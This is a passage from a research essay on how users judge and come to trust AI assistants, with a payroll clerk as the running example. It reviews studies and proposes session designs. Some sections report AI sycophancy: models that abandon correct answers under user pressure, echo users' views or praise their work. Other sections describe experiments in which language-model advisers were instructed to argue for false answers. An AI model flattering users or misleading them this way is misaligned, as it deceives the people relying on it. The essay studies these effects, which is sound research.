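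The two groups were about equally likely to call the model highly accurate, so a question about general accuracy could have missed the differences in how they used it. But Meyers and colleagues reported these differences as percentages, without the number of comments behind them, and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Some may depend on a handful of people. Participants also saw their earnings after every round, which helped them learn whether the colours meant anything, while Ruth gets no such feedback on the assistant's "95%".

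More detailed information about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same AI answers to difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the AI more often. A single score for the whole answer did not, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Scores for separate reasoning steps also lowered that confidence, and made people less likely to consult links or search the web. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. We can't attribute the differences to the level of detail alone, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was calculated.

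Showing uncertainty can also lower trust in a system overall. In the study by Li and Aral, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked confident passages in green as well as uncertain ones in orange. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that people who had seen structured warnings about the risks of using LLMs for health information rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who had not. Lower trust may be appropriate if people began with too much, but a general warning doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

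### Testing the effect of tone in a session

A researcher can test one of these cues by presenting the same answer in a plain and a confident form. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a suitable method, which is to change a few words that express certainty and leave the rest alone. For Ruth's question, the two forms could be:

- Plain: "A baker who works three days a week gets 16.8 days' paid holiday a year, which is 5.6 weeks of three days."
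- Confident: "A baker who works three days a week definitely gets 16.8 days' paid holiday a year, which is clearly 5.6 weeks of three days."

Neither version should include a confidence figure or a link, and both should give the same explanation at almost the same length. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell which cue caused the difference. Because many chatbots already sound sure, a larger study might add a hedged version, with words such as "probably".

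The eight prepared answers in the earlier session plan would work well here. Each participant sees four in plain form and four in confident form, with one of the two wrong answers in each group. Half the participants see the same answers with the forms swapped. Nobody sees the same answer in both forms, since comparing them would reveal what the researcher is testing.

Twenty participants would make 80 decisions on each form of answer. If they accepted 60% of the plain answers and 75% of the confident ones, the difference would be about twice its standard error, only just enough to distinguish it from chance, even if we treat every decision as independent. Only 20 of the decisions on each form would involve wrong answers, so a study of this size could show a large effect of tone on overall acceptance, but probably not whether tone makes people accept more errors.

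During the replay, the interviewer should ask how the participant decided what to do with an answer, without mentioning how it sounded. The researcher can then compare these reasons with what participants did. If they accepted more of the confident answers but explained their decisions by the content, the tone probably influenced them without their noticing. If they often mentioned that an answer "sounded sure" but accepted both forms equally often, they may have noticed the tone without acting on it, or come up with the reason when asked. Some participants may have checked the confident answers more often because the word "definitely" made them suspicious. The group average could hide this if others responded in the opposite way, so the researcher should also look at each person's decisions separately.

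## When the system agrees with the user

Suppose Ruth already believes that a baker who works three days a week gets 16.8 days' holiday, and the assistant gives the same figure. She will probably trust the assistant more, whatever its tone and whether or not it includes a link. Whether she should trust it more depends on how likely she was to be right, and on whether the assistant reached the figure without knowing what she thought.

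### Why agreement is persuasive

People tend to assume that they see things as they are, which psychologists call naive realism. People who agree with them therefore seem well informed, and people who disagree seem ignorant or biased. Agreement is also the easiest evidence to get early in a session. Even if Ruth knows nothing about the assistant's accuracy, she can compare its answers with her own opinions.

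Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 80 people about tools that infer a patient's mood or behaviour from phones and wearable sensors: 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers of such tools. They concluded that people judged a tool trustworthy largely by whether its output affirmed what they already believed, expected or felt.

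The participants did not try out a tool for the study. They gave video interviews of about 45 minutes in 2023, and most answers were about what they would trust if they had such a tool. The developers knew the technology from their work, and one caregiver recalled a report from an earlier study that differed from their own view of their son. The study is therefore evidence of what people think would win their trust, which may differ from what actually wins it.

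Of the 80 people Rai and colleagues interviewed, 17 mentioned agreement with their own beliefs, perspectives or experiences, and only one of those 17 was a caregiver. Agreement with trusted sources, such as a doctor, came up in 22 interviews, and 19 people wanted evidence of accuracy and validation. These counts don't support Rai and colleagues' description of agreement with prior beliefs as a "dominant" factor.

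A system's output can influence a user's view and then seem right because the user agrees with it. One adolescent said that if they began to feel the way the output described, they would "latch onto the idea more", although the idea "wasn't there before". A researcher who asks only afterwards whether the output matched the participant's view could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

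### Judging a model without feedback

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether a model's agreement with people changes what they do. They had 301 online workers predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, the workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final one, without ever learning which predictions were right.

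People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. The model gave the same answer as most of them on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right on 14 of the 20 in every group. All groups then saw the same predictions on ten more cases, which people in the pilot had felt unsure about.

Workers whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to follow it on the last ten cases, including when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and felt they understood it better. The effect on reliance was modest, and was clear only between the groups with the most and the least agreement.

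This way of judging a model worked badly because most people had been confidently wrong on six of the first 20 cases. The model that always gave the majority's answer made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed least got those six cases right and made its six mistakes on other cases, so people could have learned more from it, but they relied on it less.

In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. After that, the model's accuracy significantly affected how much people relied on it, but its earlier agreement with them had no significant overall effect. People seem to use agreement as a guide when they lack better information, so it matters most at the start. People who learned that the model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had often agreed with them,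 but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who learn that a model was usually right when it disagreed with them may start to doubt their own ability, which would be reasonable.

A final experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident they were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance among people who had felt sure when they agreed with the model. These disagreements made no reliable difference among people who had felt unsure when they agreed with it, perhaps because those people doubted themselves too. This result is more tentative because the groups worked on different cases and the researchers left out about a quarter of the participants to make the levels of agreement comparable.

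### What five agreements are worth

The value of agreement depends on how often the user is right. Suppose Ruth answers questions with two options, such as whether a payment is taxable, and the assistant answers them independently. Independence here means that the assistant is no more likely to be wrong on the questions Ruth gets wrong. If Ruth is right with probability *u* and the assistant with probability *s*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

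P(agree) = *us* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*).

Ruth wants to know whether she has a good assistant, which is right 90% of the time, or one that answers by coin flip. She starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The coin-flipper will agree with her half the time, however much she knows.

If Ruth is right 60% of the time, the good assistant agrees with her on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of questions. Each agreement multiplies the odds that she has the good assistant by 0.58 / 0.50 = 1.16. Five agreements multiply them by 1.16⁵, or about 2.1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 68%.

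If Ruth is right 95% of the time, the good assistant will agree with her on 86% of questions. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that she has the good assistant by 1.72, and five agreements raise the probability to about 94%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because a guesser will rarely pick the same one as the user. With ten equally likely options, a guesser agrees with Ruth 10% of the time. If Ruth is right 60% of the time, the good assistant agrees with her at least 54% of the time, so a single agreement multiplies the odds that the assistant is the good one by at least 5.4. An exact match on a holiday figure is therefore fairly convincing, provided Ruth and the assistant didn't both take it from the same outdated table.

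### Is it just bias?

An expert who faces an independent system should trust it more after several agreements. Lu and Yin likewise argue that people can estimate a model's accuracy well from agreement if they are almost always right when confident and the model does about equally well on other kinds of question. The calculation itself involves no confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, though Rai and colleagues warn that even trained clinicians can show this bias.

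The expert should also take disagreement seriously. If Ruth is right 95% of the time, she is right in about 68% of her disagreements with the good assistant. That justifies keeping her answer for the moment, but if she never checked, she would be wrong in almost a third of those disagreements. If she is right only 60% of the time, the assistant is right in about 86% of their disagreements.

Bias arises when people overestimate how often they are right, as many did on the speed-dating cases, or when they accept agreement without asking whether it was independent. This bias is also a problem with tools people buy to detect what they would miss. Rai and colleagues point out that such a tool must sometimes contradict its users to be of much use, and may lose their trust by doing so.

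### A system that echoes the user

So far, the assistant hasn't known what Ruth thinks. If she types "It's 16.8 days, isn't it?", it could agree just because she said so. Suppose she wants to tell the good assistant from one that echoes her opinion. The echo always agrees with her. If she is right 60% of the time, the good assistant agrees with her on any one question with a probability of 0.58, and on five in a row with a probability of 0.58⁵, or about 6.6%. The echo is therefore about 15 times as likely as the good assistant to agree with her five times in a row.

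| | Ruth is right 60% of the time | Ruth is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| How often the good assistant agrees with her | 58% | 86% |
| Good assistant or coin-flipper, after five agreements | About 2 to 1 for the good assistant | About 15 to 1 for the good assistant |
| Good assistant or echo, after five agreements | About 15 to 1 for the echo | About 2 to 1 for the echo |

Users who are often wrong should be the most suspicious of unbroken agreement, because a good assistant would have corrected them. Few real systems agree with everything, but the suspicion can be reasonable even if an echo seems unlikely beforehand. Suppose Ruth starts with a 10% chance that she has an echo, and 45% each for the good assistant and the coin-flipper. If she is right 60% of the time, five agreements raise the chance of an echo to about 70%. If she is right 95% of the time, they raise it to only about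 31%, and the good assistant remains the most likely.

### Sycophancy and trust

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may change a correct answer when the user objects, adopt the user's opinions or praise poor work. This happens partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user even if it is no more truthful.

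*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured this tendency in GPT-5.4-mini. With no special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of two-option questions, where a neutral model would have averaged about 50%. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, the model's final answer was right 59.6% of the time. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, and instructing it to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%. All versions did about equally well on a knowledge test in which the user expressed no opinion, so the instructions affected how the model handled disagreement more than what it knew.

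Several experiments suggest that people trust an agreeable system more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability, reliability and integrity. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one version of their model. Trust in the version that put accuracy first averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although the researchers had told it to be polite.

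This doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and participants had little chance to see which version was more accurate. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their versions differed in warmth and tone as well as in how often they agreed. Participants did not trust the two versions instructed to be sycophantic significantly more than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. An ordinary assistant is therefore a poor neutral comparison in an experiment on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a better design, in which people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging AI, so that researchers can tell whether agreement raises trust or challenges lower it.

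### When users notice

Obvious flattery can make people trust a system less. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or used a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

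| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang conclude that agreement increased trust when the tone was neutral and reduced trust when the agreement came with praise. Their evidence for the effect on trust is indirect because it comes from a statistical model in which the chatbot's behaviour affected how authentic it seemed, and authenticity predicted trust. One of the authenticity questions was whether the chatbot was pretending to please its users, so the authenticity ratings partly measure whether people noticed the sycophancy.

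The participants' comments fit this interpretation. Of those whose chatbot both agreed and praised, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because "I was making good points". Plain agreement may be riskier than flattery because users can take it as a tribute to their own arguments. (Flattery can work too, and Jones and colleagues treat it as a persuasive strategy.)

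*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found a similar limit. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, along with AI replies that ranged from critical to effusive. Participants trusted the AI most and rated it most competent when its replies fell between these extremes, and both ratings dropped when the replies became sycophantic. However, the conflicts were not the participants' own, and people probably spot flattery more easily when they have nothing at stake.

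Some users test for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user proposed business ideas with obvious flaws and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, or noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased a question. Several said they had lost trust in it as a result, while some people who were lonely or distressed welcomed the affirmation. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their examples don't show how many users run such tests.

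### Does a second opinion help?

Asking someone else is a less effective way to check an agreeable system than one might hope. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. A model gave an answer for each of 20 reviews and got 15 right. Some participants also saw another person's judgment of the same review.

The second opinions made people less likely to accept the model's wrong answers but also less likely to accept its right ones, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. A further experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In two of its four groups with second opinions, accuracy was lower than without them.

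People relied less on the model when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the model was right, but they did not rely on it more when a second opinion supported it. This differs from the speed-dating study, in which people relied more on a model that had agreed with them. People may be less persuaded when two advisers agree with each other than when one agrees with them. But the studies are hard to compare, because the people who judged film reviews didn't record their own answers before they saw the model's.

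Reliance fell most when the second opinions came from people who had agreed with the model on only about 30% of the reviews. The model was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so anyone who agreed with it on only six could have been right on at most 11. Participants had no way of knowing that they were doubting a fairly good model because of advisers who did little better than chance.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the available second opinions usually agreed with the model. This promising but narrow result suggests that an observer should record when a participant seeks another opinion, what prompted the request and how good the other source was.

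### How to test for it in a session

To find out whether a participant judges a system by how often it agrees with them, the researcher can again have them write down their own answers to some questions first, this time with a percentage for how sure they are. The researcher can then check how often the participant is right when confident. The more often they are, the more strongly the system's agreement with their confident answers suggests that the system is right.

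In some trials, participants should keep their own answer hidden from the system. With a live assistant, Ruth could ask half her questions neutrally ("How many days' holiday does a baker who works three days a week get?") and include her own answer in the other half ("I think it's 16.8 days. Is that right?"). Each question needs a new conversation, with any memory of earlier ones switched off. A different participant should ask the same questions with the two halves swapped, so that the easy questions aren't all asked in the same form.

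After the session, the researcher can put each question to the assistant neutrally, with the participant's answer, and with a different answer that is wrong. The researcher should ask the neutral version several times, because answers can vary by chance. If the assistant gives 16.8 days each time, its agreement with Ruth was probably independent, but if it endorses whatever figure the question contains, its agreement was no evidence that she was right. If it agrees with 12 of her 20 answers when it hasn't seen them and with 18 when it has, about six of the 18 agreements are probably due to her having stated her view.

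Participants can also reveal their views without giving an answer. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary model that Naveed and Fain tested gave more positive feedback in about 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. If Ruth asks the assistant about a letter she is proud of, the researcher should later submit the same letter without saying who wrote it or what anyone thinks of it.

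The session also needs some confident disagreements, in which the participant feels sure of an answer and the system gives another. The easiest way to arrange these is with prepared answers, after a pilot with similar people has shown which questions they answer confidently. In some disagreements the participant should be right, and in others the system. A rule that changed recently is a good source of the latter, because many payroll clerks will confidently remember the old one. The two kinds of disagreement are informative only in combination:

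| When the participant is right | When the system is right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps own answer | Keeps own answer | Trusts own opinion whatever the system says |
| Changes answer | Changes answer | Defers to the system |
| Keeps own answer | Changes answer | Checks, or can tell a good reason from a bad one |

One or two disagreements per participant are too few to classify anyone with confidence, so the researcher should look for these patterns across the whole group. The researcher should then use the replay to find out what individuals were thinking, without mentioning agreement.

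The researcher can then sort the trials by whether the system agreed with the participant and whether it was right. If trust ratings rise when the system shares the participant's mistake and fall when it correctly disagrees, they are tracking agreement rather than accuracy. Without ground-truth feedback (outside information about whether the system's answer was right), a participant may have only agreement to base a rating on.

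Finally, the researcher may want to know whether participants noticed any sycophancy. Yu and Rau provide a six-item questionnaire for this, with statements such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear." It should come after the last trust rating and the interview, because it would suggest the idea of sycophancy to participants. The researcher should also look at the items separately, because one measures only whether the response aligned with the participant's point of view. An assistant that independently gave Ruth the correct holiday figure would therefore score as slightly sycophantic.

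## What errors do to trust, with and without feedback

Even if the assistant often agrees with Ruth, it will eventually give her a wrong answer. The error will lower her trust only if she notices it, blames the assistant for it, and takes it as a sign of how the assistant will do on other questions.

| Step | How it can stop | What the observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes an error | Ruth asks only easy questions | An expert's verdict on every answer |
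| Ruth notices it | She doesn't know this year's sick-pay rate | Whether she corrects the figure or remarks on it |
| She blames the assistant | She thinks she worded the question badly | How she explains the error in the replay |
| She generalises from it | She decides it was a one-off | What she leaves to the assistant afterwards |

Suppose users notice 40% of errors, blame the system for 70% of those, and treat half of the errors they blame it for as evidence about its later answers. Only 14% of errors (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5) would then affect their trust in later answers. Steady ratings after an error don't show that participants forgave it, since most may never have noticed it. Trust can also fall without any error, for example if a user remembers an old rule and thinks a correct answer is wrong.

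### Noticing, blaming and generalising

People notice errors mainly in subjects they know. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) analysed how 111 people judged the same 40 pictures of insects and similar creatures, each with a name that an AI had supposedly chosen. Only 19 of the names were right, and nobody told participants which. About half the participants had studied entomology, and the rest knew little about insects. The novices trusted the system more and overestimated its accuracy, most likely because they missed the errors. Most of them were also computing students, which may have contributed.

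Someone who notices an error may still excuse it. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, sorted people's reactions to three kinds of error. In about 12% of reactions to factual errors, people blamed the user's input or behaviour, and in 11% they thought the AI had lacked the necessary information. They were less forgiving of invented statements, blaming the user in only 4% of reactions and expressing distrust of the AI in 18%. In 40% of reactions to biased answers, people called the error minor.

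In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) examined, among other questions, whether people generalise from the errors they notice. They had 300 people judge an AI's names for pictures of either shapes or animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a horse, while others were unfamiliar, such as a kakapo or a shape the researchers had made up. Participants almost always knew whether the AI was right about a familiar picture, but did no better than guessing on unfamiliar ones.

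They were more likely to accept an unfamiliar name if the AI had just named a familiar picture correctly. The odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would otherwise accept half the names would accept about 62%. Judging an AI this way is sensible if one that is more accurate on familiar pictures also tends to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, an error about overtime gives Ruth some reason to doubt the assistant's holiday figures, but little reason to doubt the tone of its letters.

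### An assistant that is wrong every time

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on a more extreme case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

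Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer after that conversation.

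| Experiment | People deciding | Feedback after each conversation | Last question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% | – | 48% |
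| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

People learned which advisers to follow only when they got feedback. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment favored the bad assistant, but chance could easily explain it.

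The 67% in that experiment was a poor result, though, because the adviser's last answer was always wrong and participants had been 95% sure of the right one, on average. A good record had given them reason to trust the adviser, but it also made the next error more persuasive.

Even with feedback, people were less cautious than one might expect. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% accepted its last answer, when about 40% would have switched by chance. A trust rating alone would not have shown how much they still relied on the adviser. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

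Without feedback, people still resisted many false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had heard only false claims relied on it just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

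Participants also couldn't tell which adviser was good by counting how often it agreed with them, because the researchers had every adviser agree in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two. In ordinary use, somebody who is usually right might judge advisers better by counting agreements.

Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line statement of the assistant's answer. The statement persuaded 17% of them in the last round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the first three experiments, people who rated their expertise higher were no harder to persuade, but people who liked effortful thinking were harder to persuade. An interviewer therefore can't rely on participants who call themselves experts to catch the errors.

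### Whether trust starts high, and how people treat human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of the first conversations in which people disagreed with it, before it had any record. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of their results fit this, but when they compared points at which the AI was equally likely to be right, a good record raised its success from 74% to 90%. It seems people can also gain some trust, though they have less room to do so.

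The human advisers in that experiment were other participants with the same instructions to persuade. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, so this difference doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. Almost everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly, but people with human advisers guessed no better than chance because so many thought their adviser was an AI. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to defend claims they knew little about.

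These percentages may not apply to someone like Ruth. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth, with adults recruited online, always gave feedback. The questions were difficult, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. The researchers had told the AI to argue for its assigned answer, whereas a payroll assistant isn't instructed to defend its mistakes. Feedback was either immediate and certain or absent, while Ruth might hear from a baker three weeks later that a payslip looks odd. The effect of feedback is better established, because it appeared in a comparison of the first two experiments and again within the third, which assigned feedback at random.

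### Early and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether an early or late error damages trust more. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators. Each participant watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, serious or minor, on the first image, the last image or a random one. It made no errors for the rest.

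Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Trust averaged 2.72 when the last error was serious and 3.35 when it was minor. Participants forgave early errors more easily, and one participant's opinion went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

In Freel and colleagues' study, late, serious errors reduced trust the most on average. The researchers stress that the reduction was significant only in the military role, but their overall analysis found no reliable difference between the two roles, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. It is therefore risky to conclude that these errors do the most damage only when the stakes are high.

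In the insect study, early errors seemed to damage trust more than later ones. Half the participants saw all the wrong names first, and the other half saw all the right ones first. Among participants who had studied entomology, those who saw the errors first started with low trust and mostly kept it. One noticed the improvement but said, "by then I distrusted the system". Those who saw the right names first started with high trust, then trusted the system less as errors appeared, much as AutoCoder's users did when its labels seemed to get worse. The order did not affect novices' trust.

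Both studies found that people who recognise an error tend to lose trust, but they differ on whether later right answers can restore it. The number of errors may explain the difference. In the study by Freel and colleagues, 13 right answers followed a single early error. In the insect study, 21 errors came before the first right answer, and anyone who recognised them had good reason to give up.

The ratings also came at different times. A single rating at the end comes soon after a late error, but after an early one people have had time to recover. Nourani and colleagues averaged eight ratings spread over the session, so early errors could affect all of them and late errors only the second half. I wouldn't treat either result as general, but people do seem to recover more easily from a single early error than from a run of them. Neither study followed people afterwards, so we don't know how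 long the damage from a late error lasts.

### Messages that restore trust

In the study of shapes and animals, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first ten pictures, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Trust fell by only about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when accuracy dropped. Before the last ten pictures, most participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or said that its model had been updated. The others saw no message.

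Announcing an update worked best and raised trust above its original level. A promise did about as well as no message, and denial did worst. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but they report a reliable advantage for it only over denial.

The AI had not been updated, and it was equally accurate for everyone after these messages. People who trusted it more after the announcement than at the start were therefore responding to the message, not to better answers. An observer should record any apology or update notice that a participant sees after an error, because any recovery in trust may have little to do with the answers that follow.

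### Do people give up too soon or forgive too easily?

Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests that people abandon machines too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people predict from application forms how well business students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students, with the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Four further studies supported this conclusion.

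Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who shrugs off their own bad choice of route but stops relying on a satnav that makes the same mistake. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions two possible reasons: people expect too much of algorithms to begin with, and they doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. According to a summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) says there is also evidence that the preference declines as people learn more about how well the adviser predicts.

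Reviews of the literature find no consistent preference for or against AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a slight average aversion to AI, which varied with the kind of task and what the researchers called the system. Qin, Zhou and colleagues combined more than 160 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task doesn't require personal treatment.

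Whether somebody gives up too soon depends on how good the alternative is. If Ruth gets 90% of awkward calculations right and the assistant gets 95%, going back to pen and paper after one error would double her mistakes. If the assistant has been wrong four times out of four, she should stop using it for those questions. The research on aversion mostly concerns the first situation and the experiments with the unhelpful adviser concern the second, so people may well give up on good assistants too soon and keep using bad ones too long.

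The comparison with human advisers shows signs of both. A mixed record, compared with a perfect one, reduced how often the AI persuaded people by 35 percentage points, but the drop for human advisers was only six points, which looks like aversion. Yet the AI with a mixed record persuaded people about as often as a human with a perfect one.

Forgiving errors too easily seems the greater danger for people trying out a chatbot, because usually nobody tells them about the errors. Once somebody does, they may overreact. Being able to correct errors also matters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Participants may therefore rely on a system more when they can correct its answers than when they can only accept or reject them.

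### Choosing the errors for a session

The session plan described earlier has eight prepared answers, two of them wrong. If participants have a 40% chance of noticing each error, independently of the other, 64% will notice at least one. A third error would raise this to 78%, but it would also lower the system's accuracy to 62.5%, which is low enough to turn the session into a study of distrust. It is better to keep two errors and make one easy to notice. If 80% of participants notice one and 20% notice the other, 84% will notice at least one.

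A pilot with a few payroll clerks can show how noticeable each error is and how serious it would be at work. The outdated sick-pay rate can be the easily noticed error, which shows what people do after they notice one. The error that people can find only by doing a calculation shows whether they check the system's work. To study timing separately, the researcher should put equally noticeable and serious errors in both places, or swap the two errors for half the participants.

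In the original plan, the fourth and sixth answers are wrong, and people rate their trust after every second answer. This leaves no rating that could show a recovery from the first error before the second one occurs. Moving the first error to the second answer solves this. The ratings after the second and sixth answers then show any immediate drop in trust, and those after the fourth and eighth show any recovery.

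The researcher also needs to know which errors participants missed. After the last rating, the decisions about future use, and the replay, participants can look through all eight answers and mark any they think are wrong. Any correct answers they mark count as false alarms.

### When to reveal the truth

Researchers who want to see how people judge a system in ordinary use should reveal the correct answers only at the end. Participants need the correct answer after each decision if the study measures how fast they learn from errors, but this feedback makes them more alert, so the results won't show how they would behave without it. A study of feedback itself should randomly assign participants to one of the two arrangements.

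A session without feedback can still include a small test of what feedback does. The researcher reveals which answers were wrong, then asks again, "What would you leave to it now?" Participants who missed the sick-pay error may no longer leave that task to the assistant, while those who caught it may not change their answer. The researcher should ask this before explaining who created the errors, so that participants judge the assistant they saw in the session.

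### Debriefing people who were misled

Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception. Afterwards, they explained that the adviser had argued for assigned answers, some of them false, and gave participants the correct answer to every question. They also invited comments and provided an email address for concerns.

Payroll clerks need a similar explanation, because the session could leave them with a wrong figure and an unfair opinion of the assistant. The researcher could say, "We changed two of these answers to make them wrong. You can't judge from them how often the real assistant makes mistakes." Adding that the real assistant is fine would be a mistake, because reassurance can raise trust without any evidence.

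Participants should leave with the correct figures in writing, and the researcher can check that the correction was clear by asking which sick-pay rate they will use tomorrow. It also helps to tell them that one of the errors was meant to be hard to spot, so that nobody feels foolish for missing it. The live assistant may also have made mistakes in answering the participants' free questions. If an expert finds any after the session, the researcher should send corrections before anyone uses the figures in a payroll.

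## How checking changes over weeks and months

Once Ruth starts using the assistant at work, nobody tells her which answers are wrong. She has to check them herself, which takes up time the assistant was supposed to save. Over the following weeks she will develop habits about what to check, and these may differ a lot from what she did in her first hour, when an observer was in the room.

### What people check, and how well it works

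Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for work they had already planned, such as finding or summarising papers. Participants thought aloud for half an hour and were then interviewed. They were not told until the interview that the study was about verification.

Participants mostly checked answers that clashed with something they knew or that mattered to their work. One noticed that the chatbot had got the name of an AI model slightly wrong but let it pass because the difference didn't affect the task. The same person tried to find out where a paper's data came from, because the task was to understand the data. People also checked summaries of papers they knew, at least in part, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them, where they were less able to notice a mistake.

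Six participants put off checking information until they needed it for work such as a thesis or a paper. Waiting saves effort if they discard most of the information, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. A one-hour session is too short to show whether it did.

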